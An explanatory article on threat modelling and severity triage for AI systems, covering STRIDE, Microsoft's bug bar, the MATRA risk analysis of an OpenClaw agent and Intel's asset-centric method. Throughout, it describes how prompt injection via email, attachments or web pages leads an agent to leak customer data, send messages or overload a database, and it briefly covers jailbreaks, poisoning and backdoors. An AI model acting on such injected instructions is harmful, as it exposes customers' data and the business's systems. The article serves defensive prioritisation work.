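# Threat Modelling and Triage Guidelines for Prioritising AI Security Work

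## What do threat modelling and triage guidelines each decide?

Threat modelling is the structured analysis of one system to find what could go wrong, rank the problems and decide what to do about them. A triage guideline is a rule fixed in advance that assigns priority to an issue or a design without a fresh analysis of the whole system. Security engineers used both on ordinary software long before they applied them to AI. Teams that build or run AI systems have since adopted both because they have more security problems than time and must decide which to handle first.

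Threat modelling and triage guidelines both put work in order, but they mostly do different jobs. Threat modelling starts from a design, often before anyone has found a flaw in it, while triage usually decides how soon to deal with a flaw that somebody has already reported.

### Basic terms

Suppose a shop runs an assistant built on a language model, an AI that produces text. The assistant chats with customers on the shop's website, reads the shop's incoming email, looks up orders in a database and can issue refunds.

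A threat is something that could go wrong. NIST, the US standards agency, lists many definitions in its glossary entry *threat*, and most describe any circumstance or event that could harm an organisation, its assets or individuals through a system, for instance by unauthorised access or disclosure. A customer could talk the assistant into refunding an order that never existed, and that possibility is a threat to the shop even if nobody has tried it yet.

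A vulnerability is the weakness that lets a threat come true. The CERT Coordination Center, which handles reports of software flaws, defines it as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy", and *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) uses this definition. In the shop, the vulnerability might be a refund tool that pays out whenever the model requests it and never checks the order. The word "implicit" matters a lot with AI. Few shops have a written policy that their software must not obey strangers' emails, because software couldn't do that until recently.

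An asset is something worth protecting. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* lists machine learning models and training data as assets alongside credit card data, as well as intangible assets such as customer trust. The shop's assets include its money and its customers' addresses. A trust boundary is a point where data or control passes between parts of a system that should be trusted to different degrees. An email from outside crosses a trust boundary when it reaches the assistant.

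Severity is how bad the result would be, and likelihood is how probable it is. A leak of the whole customer database would be severe but perhaps unlikely, while a wrongly granted refund of a few dollars is minor but might happen every week. NIST defines risk by combining the two. How much risk is acceptable is a separate question. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's reference work on attacks against AI, deliberately recommends no level because it depends too much on the organisation and the use. Anyone who writes a triage guideline has to settle part of that question in advance, for systems they may never see.

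An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by calling tools such as a shell, email or a database. The shop's assistant is an agent because it can issue refunds, unlike a chatbot that only answers questions.

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a language model treats as instructions. Vassilev and colleagues explain that it exploits the way an application combines the developer's instructions and outside text into a single input. The injection is direct when the user supplies it, for example by typing into a shop's chat window that the refund policy no longer applies. It is indirect when it arrives in a document, email or web page. For example, someone might email the shop an instruction to forward the last hundred customers' addresses, and the attack begins when the assistant reads the inbox for an unsuspecting employee.

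A jailbreak is a prompt a user writes to get round the restrictions on what a model will produce. Typically, the user asks the model to play a character with no rules, then asks the character for something the model would normally refuse. Jailbreaks and direct prompt injections overlap, since a user can do both in one message.

Data poisoning means corrupting a model's training data to change its later behaviour. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment on a medical dataset for predicting doses of the blood thinner Warfarin. Researchers added malicious samples at a rate of 8%, which changed the recommended dose by about 75% for half the patients.

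Model theft, also called model stealing or model extraction, means obtaining a model's inner workings or a working copy of it. An attacker can do this by sending the model enough queries. In another case that Siva Kumar and colleagues describe, researchers used 1,150 queries to recover a credit-risk model from the company BigML within ten minutes.

An attacker who copies a model this way sends only legitimate queries. Siva Kumar and colleagues list eleven kinds of deliberate attack on machine learning and say that seven of them, including poisoning and model stealing, involve no breach of access rights in the traditional sense. A security team used to ordinary software will tend to look for a break-in, even though attacks on machine learning often don't involve one.

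### How a threat model proceeds

Much current practice follows Adam Shostack's Four Question Framework, which he refined between 2006 and 2014. In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024) defends the exact wording of each question because rephrasing tends to lose something.

The first question is "What are we working on?" Shostack prefers it to "What are we building?", which invites a team to re-examine everything that already exists instead of just the part it is about to change. Teams usually answer with a data flow diagram. The *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft from the web standards body W3C, lists the diagram's basic elements as external entities (people or organisations outside the application), processes, data stores, the flows between them, and the boundaries where one authority's control ends.

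For the shop, the customer and the sender of an email are external entities, the assistant is a process and the order database is a data store. Arrows run from the customer and the sender to the assistant, and from the assistant to the database and the payment system. A boundary separates the outside world from the assistant, and another might separate the assistant from the payment system. Even this crude sketch shows that the same process reads text that anyone can write and has a tool that pays out money.

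W3C's editors regard the diagram as the main difference between threat modelling and general risk analysis. A threat model always refers to components of a specific system, whereas one can list the risks of a wedding without drawing its parts. A diagram also helps in judging between conflicting accounts of an attack that would otherwise both sound right. For example, Siva Kumar and colleagues describe an attacker who adds noise to an X-ray image so that a model reads a normal scan as abnormal, and they state that this needs no special privileges. The reviewer in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020) sketched such a system and objected that an attacker may be able to alter a copy of the image, but needs special privileges to put it back into the hospital's image store.

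The next question is "What can go wrong?" Shostack chose the plain phrase to keep teams from arguing about what counts as a threat. People can answer it by free discussion, by tracing the steps of a past attack, or by using a list of prompts. The best-known list is STRIDE, an acronym for six categories. The simplest way to use it is to check each element of the diagram against all six.

| STRIDE category | Meaning | Example in the shop |
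|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Claiming a false identity | Someone poses as another customer to ask about that customer's order |
| Tampering | Changing data without authorisation | An attacker edits the refund policy that the assistant reads |
| Repudiation | Doing something and then denying it | A customer denies requesting a refund, and the shop has no log |
| Information disclosure | Leaking data to people who should not have it | The assistant puts one customer's address in a reply to another |
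| Denial of service | Crashing or overloading a system | Thousands of very long messages stall the assistant |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights one should not have | A chat message triggers a refund that only a manager may approve |

STRIDE helps beginners who might otherwise forget a whole category of threat. Microsoft cautions that it can miss design flaws that only thinking like an attacker reveals. This limitation is greater with AI, because the categories describe effects and the analyst has to supply the causes. The reviewer on the Shostack + Friends Blog would not expect analysts using STRIDE to discover attacks like the X-ray one without special training. The same presumably holds for the malicious email, which an analyst would find under "information disclosure" only if they already knew that a model may follow instructions in the text it reads.

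Once the team has listed the threats, it asks, "What are we going to do about it?" It can reduce, eliminate or accept a threat, or transfer it to someone else, such as an insurer. Sometimes the best answer is to drop a feature. Shostack gives the example of a sign-up process that collects pictures of identity documents that nobody uses again, which leaves the company with a heavy duty to protect data it does not need.

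Teams also rank threats at this point, though none of the four questions mentions ranking. Microsoft has its teams record who would carry out each threat, what that person would need beforehand, what they would do and what would follow. The teams then rate the severity so that engineers know what to fix first. The framework supplies no scale for that rating, so a team has to bring one, often a triage guideline.

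The last question, "Did we do a good job?", began as a mechanical check that the team had a diagram, had found some threats and had filed them as tasks. Shostack later widened it to cover whether the work was effective and worth repeating. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by a group of practitioners that included Shostack, uses "a good enough job" instead. That wording is easier on beginners, but Shostack thinks it distracts from the long run, when a team can see whether outside testers and incident reports turn up fewer problems than before.

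### Microsoft's two documents of 2019

In November 2019, Microsoft published guidance on threat modelling and triage for machine learning. The announcement, *Solving the challenge of securing AI and machine learning systems*, identified the lack of a common terminology as the problem. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, which Microsoft produced with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, provided the terms, and two other documents applied them.

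*Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) is for security design reviews of products that contain AI or depend on it. For triage, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote a supplement to Microsoft's "bug bar", the table the company uses to rate security flaws. Siva Kumar and colleagues directed engineers to the threat modelling document to identify threats and plan countermeasures, and then to the bug bar for a rating, such as critical or important, that fits into incident response. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) offers the threat modelling guidance to developers and the bug bar to the people who respond to security incidents. Both were needed, since 25 of the 28 businesses in the survey Microsoft reported there did not have the right tools to secure their machine learning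 systems.

Both documents give the same example of data poisoning. A company trains a model on oil futures prices that it copies from a well-known website, and an attacker then breaks into the website and alters the figures.

A design review takes place before any incident. Marshall and colleagues tell reviewers to assume that the training data and its provider are already compromised, then ask how the team would know if someone had tampered with the data, who can contribute to it, and whether the team could isolate the bad entries and go back to an earlier version of the model. The team then uses the answers to change the design, for example by adding a daily check for unusual shifts in the data or choosing a training method that tolerates some bad samples.

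An incident responder encounters the same threat as a report that the website has been altered and last night's model was trained on it. The responder first has to decide what kind of problem this is and whether it can wait until Monday. The design questions are still useful, but they can be answered later. Marshall and colleagues give a short description of each threat for the responder to compare with the report, and they cover only malicious behaviour that would lead to a security incident or a fix.

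Both documents are now out of date. The eleven threats in the design-review document do not include prompt injection, and the online copy of the triage document no longer shows ratings. It refers readers to a newer table, which Microsoft announced in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023). An early review on the Shostack + Friends Blog argued that the design-review document's long lists of questions implied that a security adviser arrives at the end of a project, when changes are expensive. The reviewer suggested putting the questions in the future tense, so that "how would you know?" becomes "how will you know?". Microsoft's later *Threat modeling AI* similarly describes threat modelling as an ongoing engineering mindset rather than a one-time checklist.

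### The kinds of triage guideline

The bug bar is a published severity table that maps a type of flaw and its effect to a level such as Critical or Low. It is useful for companies that receive many reports from outside researchers, because researchers can see in advance roughly how the company will react. Microsoft uses its current table for AI in this way, and also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit.

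A severity score is a number or category computed from rated factors. The standard example is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which software companies use for ordinary flaws. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), the AI company Anthropic proposed a framework in June 2026 for scoring the severity of jailbreaks, modelled it explicitly on CVSS, and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

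A design checklist is a short list of threats or conditions that a team checks a design against before release. Some of the 2019 review questions would work as entries. For example, "Are you training from user-supplied inputs?" has a yes or no answer that a team can give before writing any code.

| Method | What it needs | What it produces | Use on a design with no known flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | A description of one system | Ranked threats and a response to each | Yes |
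| Severity table | A flaw and its effect | A level | Only once someone has named a flaw |
| Severity score | A flaw and ratings of its factors | A number or category | Only once someone has named a flaw |
| Design checklist | A description of a design | The conditions the design fails to meet | Yes |

Severity tables and severity scores can therefore only rate an issue that someone has already identified, whether or not it has happened. If the shop's threat model includes "an email makes the assistant send out customers' addresses", the team can look that up in a table as easily as if a customer had reported it. But a table or score won't help the team find that threat in the shop's diagram. A checklist can, if its author thought of malicious email.

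In practice, the methods often borrow from each other. Threat modellers rely on STRIDE, a list fixed in advance, for part of their analysis. The 2019 design-review document includes a severity rating for nearly every threat it describes. For model inversion, where an attacker reconstructs private training data from a model's answers, Marshall and colleagues use the standard bug bar's rating, which is important by default and critical if the attack exposes sensitive or personal data. Triage guidelines borrow from threat modelling too. The triage document follows the list of attacks in *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, so every row contains threat analysis that somebody did earlier with a typical system in mind.

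A rating based on a typical system may not fit the one at hand, and some ratings depend on the kind of system. Marshall and colleagues rate model stealing as important for "security-sensitive models" and moderate otherwise, so the reader still has to work out what the model is for and what an attacker could do with a copy.

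## How does a full threat model rank the risks of an AI agent?

A threat model covers one system, so the analyst can rate each threat by who might attack that system and what its owner would lose. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) works through such an analysis for an AI agent. MATRA, short for Modeling Attacks and Threats for Risk Assessment, adapts a general NIST guide to risk assessment. The analyst diagrams the system, asks the owner how bad various losses would be, traces how each loss could happen and rates how likely it is.

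The owner therefore judges the harm before anyone looks for attacks. This keeps the work manageable, because the analyst can concentrate on the worst harms and skip attacks that wouldn't cause any harm the owner cares about.

### A booking business with an agent

Van hamme and colleagues model a solo developer who sells an online booking platform to other businesses. The developer uses OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that connects a language model to tools on the user's computer. The developer gives the agent instructions over the messaging app Telegram, and an email plugin lets it read and answer customers' support messages. The agent can run shell commands, operate a web browser, change files, send messages and store long-term memories.

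The agent can also query the production database, which holds customer details, bookings and invoices. The platform's website, payment system and reporting dashboard all depend on it, so any damage to the database quickly affects paying customers. The database password is in a file in the agent's working folder, next to keys for outside services.

OpenClaw can run shell commands in a sandbox, a container that isolates them from the rest of the computer, but the developer has not turned the sandbox on. This is realistic because, according to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, sandboxing is off by default and OpenClaw runs shell commands on the main machine without asking the user first.

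Van hamme and colleagues find seven assets in their diagram of this system: the keys and passwords, the messaging accounts, the files in the working folder, the agent's memory, the agent application itself, the database and the platform's end users. They count the end users because customers trust messages from the developer, so an attacker who controls the agent could trick them into giving up their passwords.

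Next, the analyst picks the threat sources, which are the people or conditions that could cause harm. NIST's list runs from careless users to nation-states, and MATRA keeps only those with a credible motive and a way in. Four remain for the booking business:

- a malicious customer with low technical capability, who can write to the support address;
- a competitor with moderate capability, who wants the customer database or the source code;
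- an opportunistic outsider with low to moderate capability, who plants instructions in web pages that the agent might visit;
- an accident, where the agent makes a mistake and nobody attacks at all.

For each asset, the owner then rates the harm if someone reads it without permission (a loss of confidentiality), if someone changes it wrongly (integrity), or if it stops working (availability). A High rating means major disruption or heavy financial loss, with a long recovery or no recovery at all. This exercise produces nine impact scenarios.

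| Asset | Impact scenario | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Keys and passwords | An attacker obtains the keys | High |
| Messaging accounts | The agent sends unauthorised messages to customers or contacts | High |
| Working files | Source code or secrets leak | High |
| Agent's memory | An attacker plants false long-term memories | Moderate |
| Database | Heavy queries disrupt bookings and payments | High |
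| Database | Customers' details and bookings leak | High |
| Database | Booking or invoice records become corrupted | High |
| Agent application | A changed setting weakens the security controls | High |
| End users | Messages from the agent trick customers into giving up passwords | High |

Eight of the nine scenarios have the same impact rating, so the developer has to decide what to fix first almost entirely by likelihood.

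### From a harm to its causes

To estimate likelihood, the analyst draws an attack tree for each scenario, with the attacker's goal at the root and the ways of achieving it branching off below. Schneier (1999) proposed this technique in *Attack Trees* as a way to model threats against computer systems.

MATRA's trees have four levels. At the root is the impact scenario, such as the leak of customers' details. Below it are the objectives that an attacker must achieve, then the techniques for each objective, and finally the concrete routes by which a technique could work in this particular system. (Van hamme and colleagues call the routes "vectors".)

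To leak customer data, an attacker has two objectives, to manipulate the agent and to make it send the data outside the business. One technique for the first is indirect prompt injection, and one route for it is a support email with instructions hidden in an attachment. If the agent follows them, it looks up other customers' records and sends them out while handling that one message. Nobody has to approve any step, so the developer may only find out afterwards.

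Most attack techniques come from published catalogues, including those of MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, and OWASP, a software security non-profit. The attack routes come from the diagram, which shows that this agent reads customers' email and can also open the database.

The second objective depends on the kind of harm. For a leak, data has to leave; for corrupted records, the agent has to make an unauthorised change; and for an outage, it has to use too many resources. In accidents, unexpected model behaviour replaces manipulation. Van hamme and colleagues leave out routes that make no sense for a scenario, so the tree for corrupted records contains no ways to smuggle data out.

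### Rating the likelihood

For every route, the analyst makes two judgements. Capability fit compares what the attacker can do with the skill that the route requires.

| Attacker's capability | Route needs low skill | Route needs moderate skill | Route needs high skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | High |
| Moderate | High | High | Moderate |
| Low | High | Moderate | Low |

The other judgement is the residual success likelihood, which is how likely the route is to work given the security controls already in place. If no control applies to a route, this likelihood is High. The analyst uses another table to combine the two ratings.

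| Capability fit | Residual success low | Residual success moderate | Residual success high |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Moderate | High | High |
| Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
| Low | Low | Low | Moderate |

Van hamme and colleagues think the malicious customer needs no skill beyond writing a convincing email, so even an attacker with low capability is a High fit. Nothing stops the email from reaching the agent, so the residual success likelihood is also High, and the two ratings combine to High.

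A scenario usually has several routes, and MATRA merges their ratings in two steps. Within each objective, the analyst takes the highest likelihood among the routes, because an attacker will choose the easiest one. The analyst then takes the lowest of these values across the objectives, because all of them must succeed for the harm to occur:

likelihood of scenario = lowest, over all objectives, of (highest likelihood among the routes to that objective)

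Suppose a burglar wants to steal a piano. He can easily get in through any of ten open windows, but he is still unlikely to take the piano if it only fits through a locked door. Keeping that door locked protects the piano more than closing nine of the ten windows.

Finally, the analyst looks up the risk in a third table.

| Likelihood | Low impact | Moderate impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
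| High | 3 (Moderate) | 6 (High) | 9 (Very High) |
| Moderate | 2 (Low) | 4 (Moderate) | 6 (High) |
| Low | 1 (Very Low) | 2 (Low) | 3 (Moderate) |

Van hamme and colleagues publish risk scores for three of the nine scenarios, and all three concern the database. Each score is the product of a likelihood and an impact, both rated from 1 to 3, although specialists dispute whether multiplying such ratings makes sense.

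### Stolen customer data

The leak of customers' details scores 9 in the default configuration, which follows from the tables. Both objectives are rated High because each has at least one open route that a customer with little skill can use, so the lower of the two ratings is also High. The impact is High because disclosing personal data has legal consequences.

Turning on the sandbox and giving it no network access stops the agent from uploading the records with a shell command, so the residual likelihood for that route falls to Low. But the agent can still send the data in an email, or put it in the address of an image in its Telegram reply, which the app loads automatically. Both routes work outside the sandbox. OpenClaw's *What gets sandboxed* lists the gateway, the central program that handles messages, among the parts that stay on the host machine. The risk score uses the highest likelihood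 among the outgoing routes, which is still High, so the score remains 9.

A container with no network access would normally cut the agent off from the database too, so it couldn't look up anybody's records. Van hamme and colleagues note that the database must stay reachable for the tool to be useful, so a working version of this sandbox presumably has to allow that one connection.

To bring the risk down to 3, they add an allow-list that restricts whom the agent may email, and output sanitisation, which removes or rewrites links that carry data. With both controls in place, they rate every outgoing route Low. The manipulation objective stays High because reading customers' emails is part of the agent's job and no current defence reliably stops prompt injection. The scenario's likelihood is the lower of these two ratings, so it falls to Low and the risk falls to 3.

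The calculation gives this last figure only if the sandbox stays on and every outgoing route requires at least moderate skill. The sandbox is necessary because neither new control affects an upload by shell command. If a route needs little skill, the customer is a High fit for it, and the combination table turns a High fit and a Low residual likelihood into Moderate. The risk would then be 6. A risk of 6 seems the more natural reading, given how little skill the attack is supposed to need.

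The controls may also be weaker than their ratings. The attacker in this scenario is a customer, and the agent has to answer customers, so the allow-list may well include the attacker's address. The agent could then put the stolen records in its reply. Van hamme and colleagues also mention that the browser runs outside the container and can carry data out, and neither the allow-list nor the sanitisation of replies restricts it. If either route stays fully open, the risk is still 9. A developer should test both routes before relying on the lower score.

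### Corrupted records without an attacker

In the corrupted-records scenario, the developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The agent writes a valid database command but leaves out the condition that the bookings must be unpaid, so the command also cancels paid and confirmed bookings. Customers receive false cancellation notices, the payment system tries to refund them, and the revenue reports are wrong.

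This is a non-adversarial failure, meaning harm that the AI system causes without an attacker. Capability fit applies only to attackers, so the analyst instead rates how likely the mistake is. Van hamme and colleagues rate it Moderate. They rate the other objective, carrying out the harmful change, High because the agent can write to the database freely. The lower of the two ratings is Moderate and the impact is High, which gives a risk of 6.

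They get a risk of 6 by departing from the combination table. No control reduces the chance of a mistaken command, so its residual likelihood is High. The table combines that with the Moderate inherent likelihood to give High, so an analyst who followed the table alone would get a risk of 9. For accidents, however, they cap the combined likelihood at the inherent likelihood, so it stays Moderate. This is sensible because a lack of controls can't make the model err more often than it already does.

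The impact rating is less consistent. The owner rates the impact of wrong database changes as High if an attacker makes them and Moderate if they are accidental. MATRA gives each scenario the highest rating across all threat sources, so the accident is also rated High. With a Moderate rating, its risk would be 4. High may be the better rating given the refunds and false cancellations in the example, but then the owner should correct the original Moderate rating.

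The proposed control is a read-only database account, which stops the agent from changing any records. This reduces the likelihood of a harmful change to Low and the risk from 6 to 3, or from 4 to 2 with the accidental impact rating. The control works without reducing the number of mistakes the model makes.

With a read-only account, the agent also can't cancel the unpaid bookings, which is what the developer wanted it to do. The score doesn't include this drawback. Van hamme and colleagues suggest another option that keeps the feature, in which a person confirms each change before the database makes it permanent. They publish no score for that option, and the score would depend on how carefully the developer reads the changes.

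### An overloaded database

In the third scenario, a competitor plants an instruction in a web page that the developer asks the agent to research. The agent then runs a query so large that it uses up the database's capacity and takes the booking platform down for everyone.

The default risk is 9, and this figure is robust. A competitor with moderate capability is at least a Moderate fit for any route, whatever skill the route needs, so every route without a control is rated High.

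Van hamme and colleagues propose that the database stop any query that runs too long, reject queries with high estimated resource use and cap the number of simultaneous connections. With these limits, they rate the overload objective Low, which lowers the risk to 3.

Here the tables give a risk of 3 only if every way of overloading the database requires high skill. If a route needs only low or moderate skill, a competitor with moderate capability is a High fit. A Low residual likelihood reduces that to Moderate, which gives a risk of 6. Asking a database for far too much data doesn't require expertise, so the published tables probably support a score of 6. The query limits still help, but by less than the published score suggests.

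### Which control changes the ranking

The table below lets the developer compare the controls. It uses Van hamme and colleagues' published scores where available. The other entries follow from their rule, because a control that closes no route in a scenario's tree leaves the score unchanged. For example, a read-only account doesn't lower the score for stealing customers' details, because the theft only requires reading them.

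| Control | Customer data stolen | Database overloaded | Records corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (default) | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Network sandbox | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Network sandbox, email allow-list and output sanitisation | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Query limits | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Read-only database account | 9 | 9 | 3 |

The sandbox is the best-known protection in the table, but it changes none of the three scores. Van hamme and colleagues list it among the controls that reduce risk, and it does close some routes, but in each scenario an equally easy route stays open. On the published scores, a developer with one free afternoon would do better to set the query limits, after which the data leak alone ranks highest. Once the outgoing channels are also closed, the agent's own mistake is the most serious of the three risks.

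A general list of threats can't give this answer. OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, for comparison, covers the same software without considering any particular user. It follows ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and sorts 13 threats into three priority levels. The top level includes direct prompt injection and malicious add-ons that steal passwords. Indirect prompt injection, which the malicious customer would use, is one level lower.

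The ranking leaves out unauthorised message sending, although the maintainers catalogue that threat and rate its residual risk Medium in OpenClaw's *Collection and exfiltration (AML.TA0009, AML.TA0010)*. They rate data theft by fetching a web address High. These ratings may be fair for OpenClaw users in general, but in the booking business, message sending is one of the channels that keep the risk at 9 after the developer turns on the sandbox.

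The maintainers leave out accidents because they set out to document adversarial threats. They also treat reports of prompt injection as out of scope unless the attack bypasses a security boundary. An attack that makes an agent send out customers' records with its permitted email tool might not bypass one, even though Van hamme and colleagues score this as one of the two worst risks for the developer.

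General documents can also mislead readers about which protections a system starts with. The diagram in OpenClaw's threat model labels the Docker sandbox as the default, so a reader could easily assume that the sandbox is on. A developer who relied on that label would count on a protection the system doesn't have.

### How reliable the ratings are

The likelihoods in MATRA are expert judgements. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge this and try to limit the problem by using coarse scales and showing the rating for every route, so that others can challenge each one. But with coarse scales, a small change of opinion can push a rating over a boundary. In the recalculations above, whether a route needs low or moderate skill can decide whether the remaining risk of a data leak is 6 or 3.

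Better data would help, but it is hard to get. Buldas, Gadyatskaya and colleagues (2018) observe in *Attribute Evaluation on Attack Trees with Incomplete Information* that analysts rarely have reliable values for all the lowest points of an attack tree. Sometimes the data is inconsistent, and sometimes it describes a point higher up. The developer might know from old logs how often the agent has damaged records, but not how often each type of mistake caused the damage. Their method therefore lets analysts also enter values higher in the tree, which constrain the rest, whereas MATRA's ratings start at the individual routes.

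Two other investigations of OpenClaw base their likelihood ratings on evidence. MITRE (2026) mapped the steps in known attack paths and looked for recurring techniques, such as direct and indirect prompt injection and changes to the agent's configuration. It estimates real-world likelihood from how often a technique appears and how mature the attacks are. This grounds the ratings in actual cases, but it favours techniques that investigators have already seen, and a common technique may have no route into a given business.

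*Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (2026) sets out an experimental procedure for attacking the system, recording what happens and estimating how often a security boundary fails. The procedure gives an average failure rate across language models and the rate for the most vulnerable one. The booking business could use it to replace a general rating of High with a measured failure rate for the model it runs, though it would need to repeat the tests after changing models.

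A tree can also miss threats, because it contains only the attacks that the analyst thinks of or finds in a catalogue. Van hamme and colleagues point out that the structure at least makes a gap easy to repair. When someone publishes a new technique for manipulating agents, the analyst can see which objective it serves and which scenarios need a new rating.

Van hamme and colleagues warn that the rule for combining likelihoods may understate the risk when several moderate routes interact. Suppose three independent routes each have a 40% chance of success. The rule rates them together the same as a single route, but the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. They therefore advise analysts to consider all the feasible routes together (the full attack surface) as well as the easiest one. By that measure the sandbox has some benefit, because it removes routes even where the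 score stays the same.

The rule can also overstate the risk. If two objectives each have an independent 50% chance of success, both succeed only 25% of the time, but the rule still gives the rating for 50%. This error is probably small for prompt injection. An agent that has accepted some of an attacker's instructions will often carry out the rest, so the objectives are far from independent.

Van hamme and colleagues demonstrate MATRA on one fictional business with a single agent. They don't test whether two analysts would give the same ratings, and they expect that MATRA may need extending for systems in which several agents communicate. Their ranking is best read as a structured argument about what to fix first, which the developer can check and revise.

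### Intel's asset-centric method

Intel researchers designed an asset-centric method for keeping up with new attacks without analysing the product again each time, a problem that MATRA only partly solves (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, *Threat Modeling for AI*, 2025). *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (2024) presents an earlier version of the idea, which combines a seven-step procedure with a searchable store of published knowledge to identify threats automatically.

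MATRA also starts from assets, but these are things the business values, such as the customer database. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues use eight types of asset that make up an AI system, including its inputs, outputs, datasets and model parameters. For each asset, the analyst records which of nine capabilities an attacker could gain. Four are degrees of reading it, four are degrees of changing it, and the last is blocking access to it.

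The most distinctive capability is "contribute", which means adding to an asset without being able to read the rest of it. For example, a customer who emails the booking business can contribute to the agent's input. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues say this is the capability that makes prompt injection possible.

Separately, the analyst breaks each known attack down into the minimum capabilities it needs. In a backdoor attack, for example, someone trains a hidden trigger into a model and later uses it to control the output. The attacker must be able to contribute to the training data and make limited changes to the deployed model's input. The attack is in scope for the product if the attacker could gain both capabilities, and out of scope otherwise.

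When researchers publish a new attack, the analyst compares its requirements with the capabilities already on record. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues have written software that automates this comparison. The method also covers parts that a team gets from elsewhere and can't inspect. For a ready-made model, the team writes down what an attacker might have done to it beforehand and justifies that assumption with evidence such as records of the model's origin or its maker's reputation.

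The method produces no ranking score. For the booking business, it could place both the data leak and the database overload in scope, but the developer would still have to decide which to fix first. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues recommend combining the method with others that trace individual attacks through a product. A team could use the asset-centric record to find out quickly whether a new attack is possible, and draw an attack tree only if it is.

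## How does a severity table rank a reported AI flaw?

With a severity table, the person who handles a report (the triager) only has to find the right row and establish a few facts. MATRA requires a diagram of the system, an owner who can judge each loss and an attack tree for every harm. A company that receives hundreds of reports from outside researchers can't do all this for each one.

Microsoft publishes a severity table for AI systems. The Microsoft Security Response Center, which investigates reports about the company's products, uses it to rate flaws as Low, Moderate, Important or Critical.

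### The rows of Microsoft's table

Microsoft's severity table rates prompt injection as Critical if an attacker can steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. The rating is Important if the user first has to do something, such as click a link. If the attacker can only influence the model's output, the table gives no severity rating.

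Andrew Paverd, a research manager at Microsoft, said in The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Hunting for AI Bug Bounty* (2024) that Microsoft acts immediately on a flaw that can harm other users. If a prompt only makes the AI behave slightly differently, the team first checks whether the report qualifies.

The same ratings apply to input perturbation, where an attacker slightly alters a valid input so that the model gets it wrong. For example, the altered X-ray in Microsoft's 2019 guidance makes a model misread a healthy patient's scan. The attack steals no data and performs no action for another user, so the table lists no severity for it. A hospital using the table would need to add a row. The shop with the refund assistant would too, because a customer who persuades the assistant to give a false refund takes the shop's money without affecting other users.

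The rating of a flaw that discloses information depends on what the attacker learns and how confidential it is. The table's rows for these flaws cover only information that an attacker infers by using the model. If someone finds the training data in a badly configured storage account, Microsoft rates that as an ordinary security flaw.

| What the attacker learns | Highly Confidential or Confidential | General | Public |
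|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a record was in the training data (membership inference) | Moderate | Low | Low |
| A sensitive property of the whole training set (property inference) | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Unknown details of a training record (attribute inference) | Important | Moderate | Low |
| A whole training record (training data reconstruction) | Important | Moderate | Low |
| Another user's input to the model (input extraction) | Important | Low | Low |
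| The model's architecture or weights (model theft) | Critical | Important | Low |

The four classes of data come from Microsoft's table for online services. Data is Highly Confidential if its disclosure, alteration or destruction would significantly harm the business or its shareholders, partners or customers, and Confidential if the harm would be moderate. General data is business data that is not meant for the public, and Public data is meant for anyone.

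In this part of the table, only model theft can be Critical. A flaw that lets a stranger reconstruct customers' confidential records from a model is Important, whereas one that lets a stranger copy the confidential model itself is Critical. The AI table also rates the top two data classes alike, but the online services table separates them. A missing access check that exposes another customer's highly confidential data is Critical in the online services table, but if the same data leaks because a model repeats what that customer typed, the flaw is only Important. The AI table gives no reason for this, though Microsoft may consider leaks through a model harder to aim at a particular victim.

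Microsoft doesn't count extracting a system prompt as a vulnerability. The system prompt is the developer's standing instructions to the model, such as a shop's refund policy. A developer who adopts Microsoft's rule should keep passwords out of the system prompt, since nobody will treat its disclosure as urgent.

Microsoft does not assign severity levels to harmful content. It lists eleven categories, including hate speech, self-harm, election misinformation and help with chemical or biological weapons, and decides only whether a report is in scope for investigation. It considers how deep the model's answer went, how available the information already was and how the user interacted with the model. The decision mainly concerns finished services rather than experimental or internal ones.

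### Three invented reports

Suppose a company sells an office assistant and a few specialised models, and has adopted Microsoft's table. Three reports arrive on the same morning:

- A researcher emailed hidden instructions to a colleague's test account. The assistant followed them and sent the researcher other messages from that mailbox.
- A researcher can tell whether a particular person's record was in the training data of a model that predicts missed appointments at an HIV clinic.
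- A user wrote a jailbreak that makes the assistant explain how to produce a poisonous gas.

| Report | Facts that decide the result | Result | Facts the table doesn't mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked mail | Whose data leaks, and whether the victim has to act | Critical, or Important if the victim has to act | How many mailboxes are exposed, what the messages contain, whether anyone would notice |
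| Membership inference | How sure the attacker can be, and the class of the training data | Moderate if the data is confidential, otherwise Low | What membership reveals about a person |
| Jailbreak | The type of content, and how available the information already is | In scope or out of scope | How many people use the assistant, and how old they are |

The leaked mail is the easiest to rate. The flaw is Critical because the instructions came from an untrusted email, the messages belonged to someone else and the victim didn't click on anything. The prompt injection rows don't use the data classes, so the rating is the same whether the messages contain lunch invitations or merger plans.

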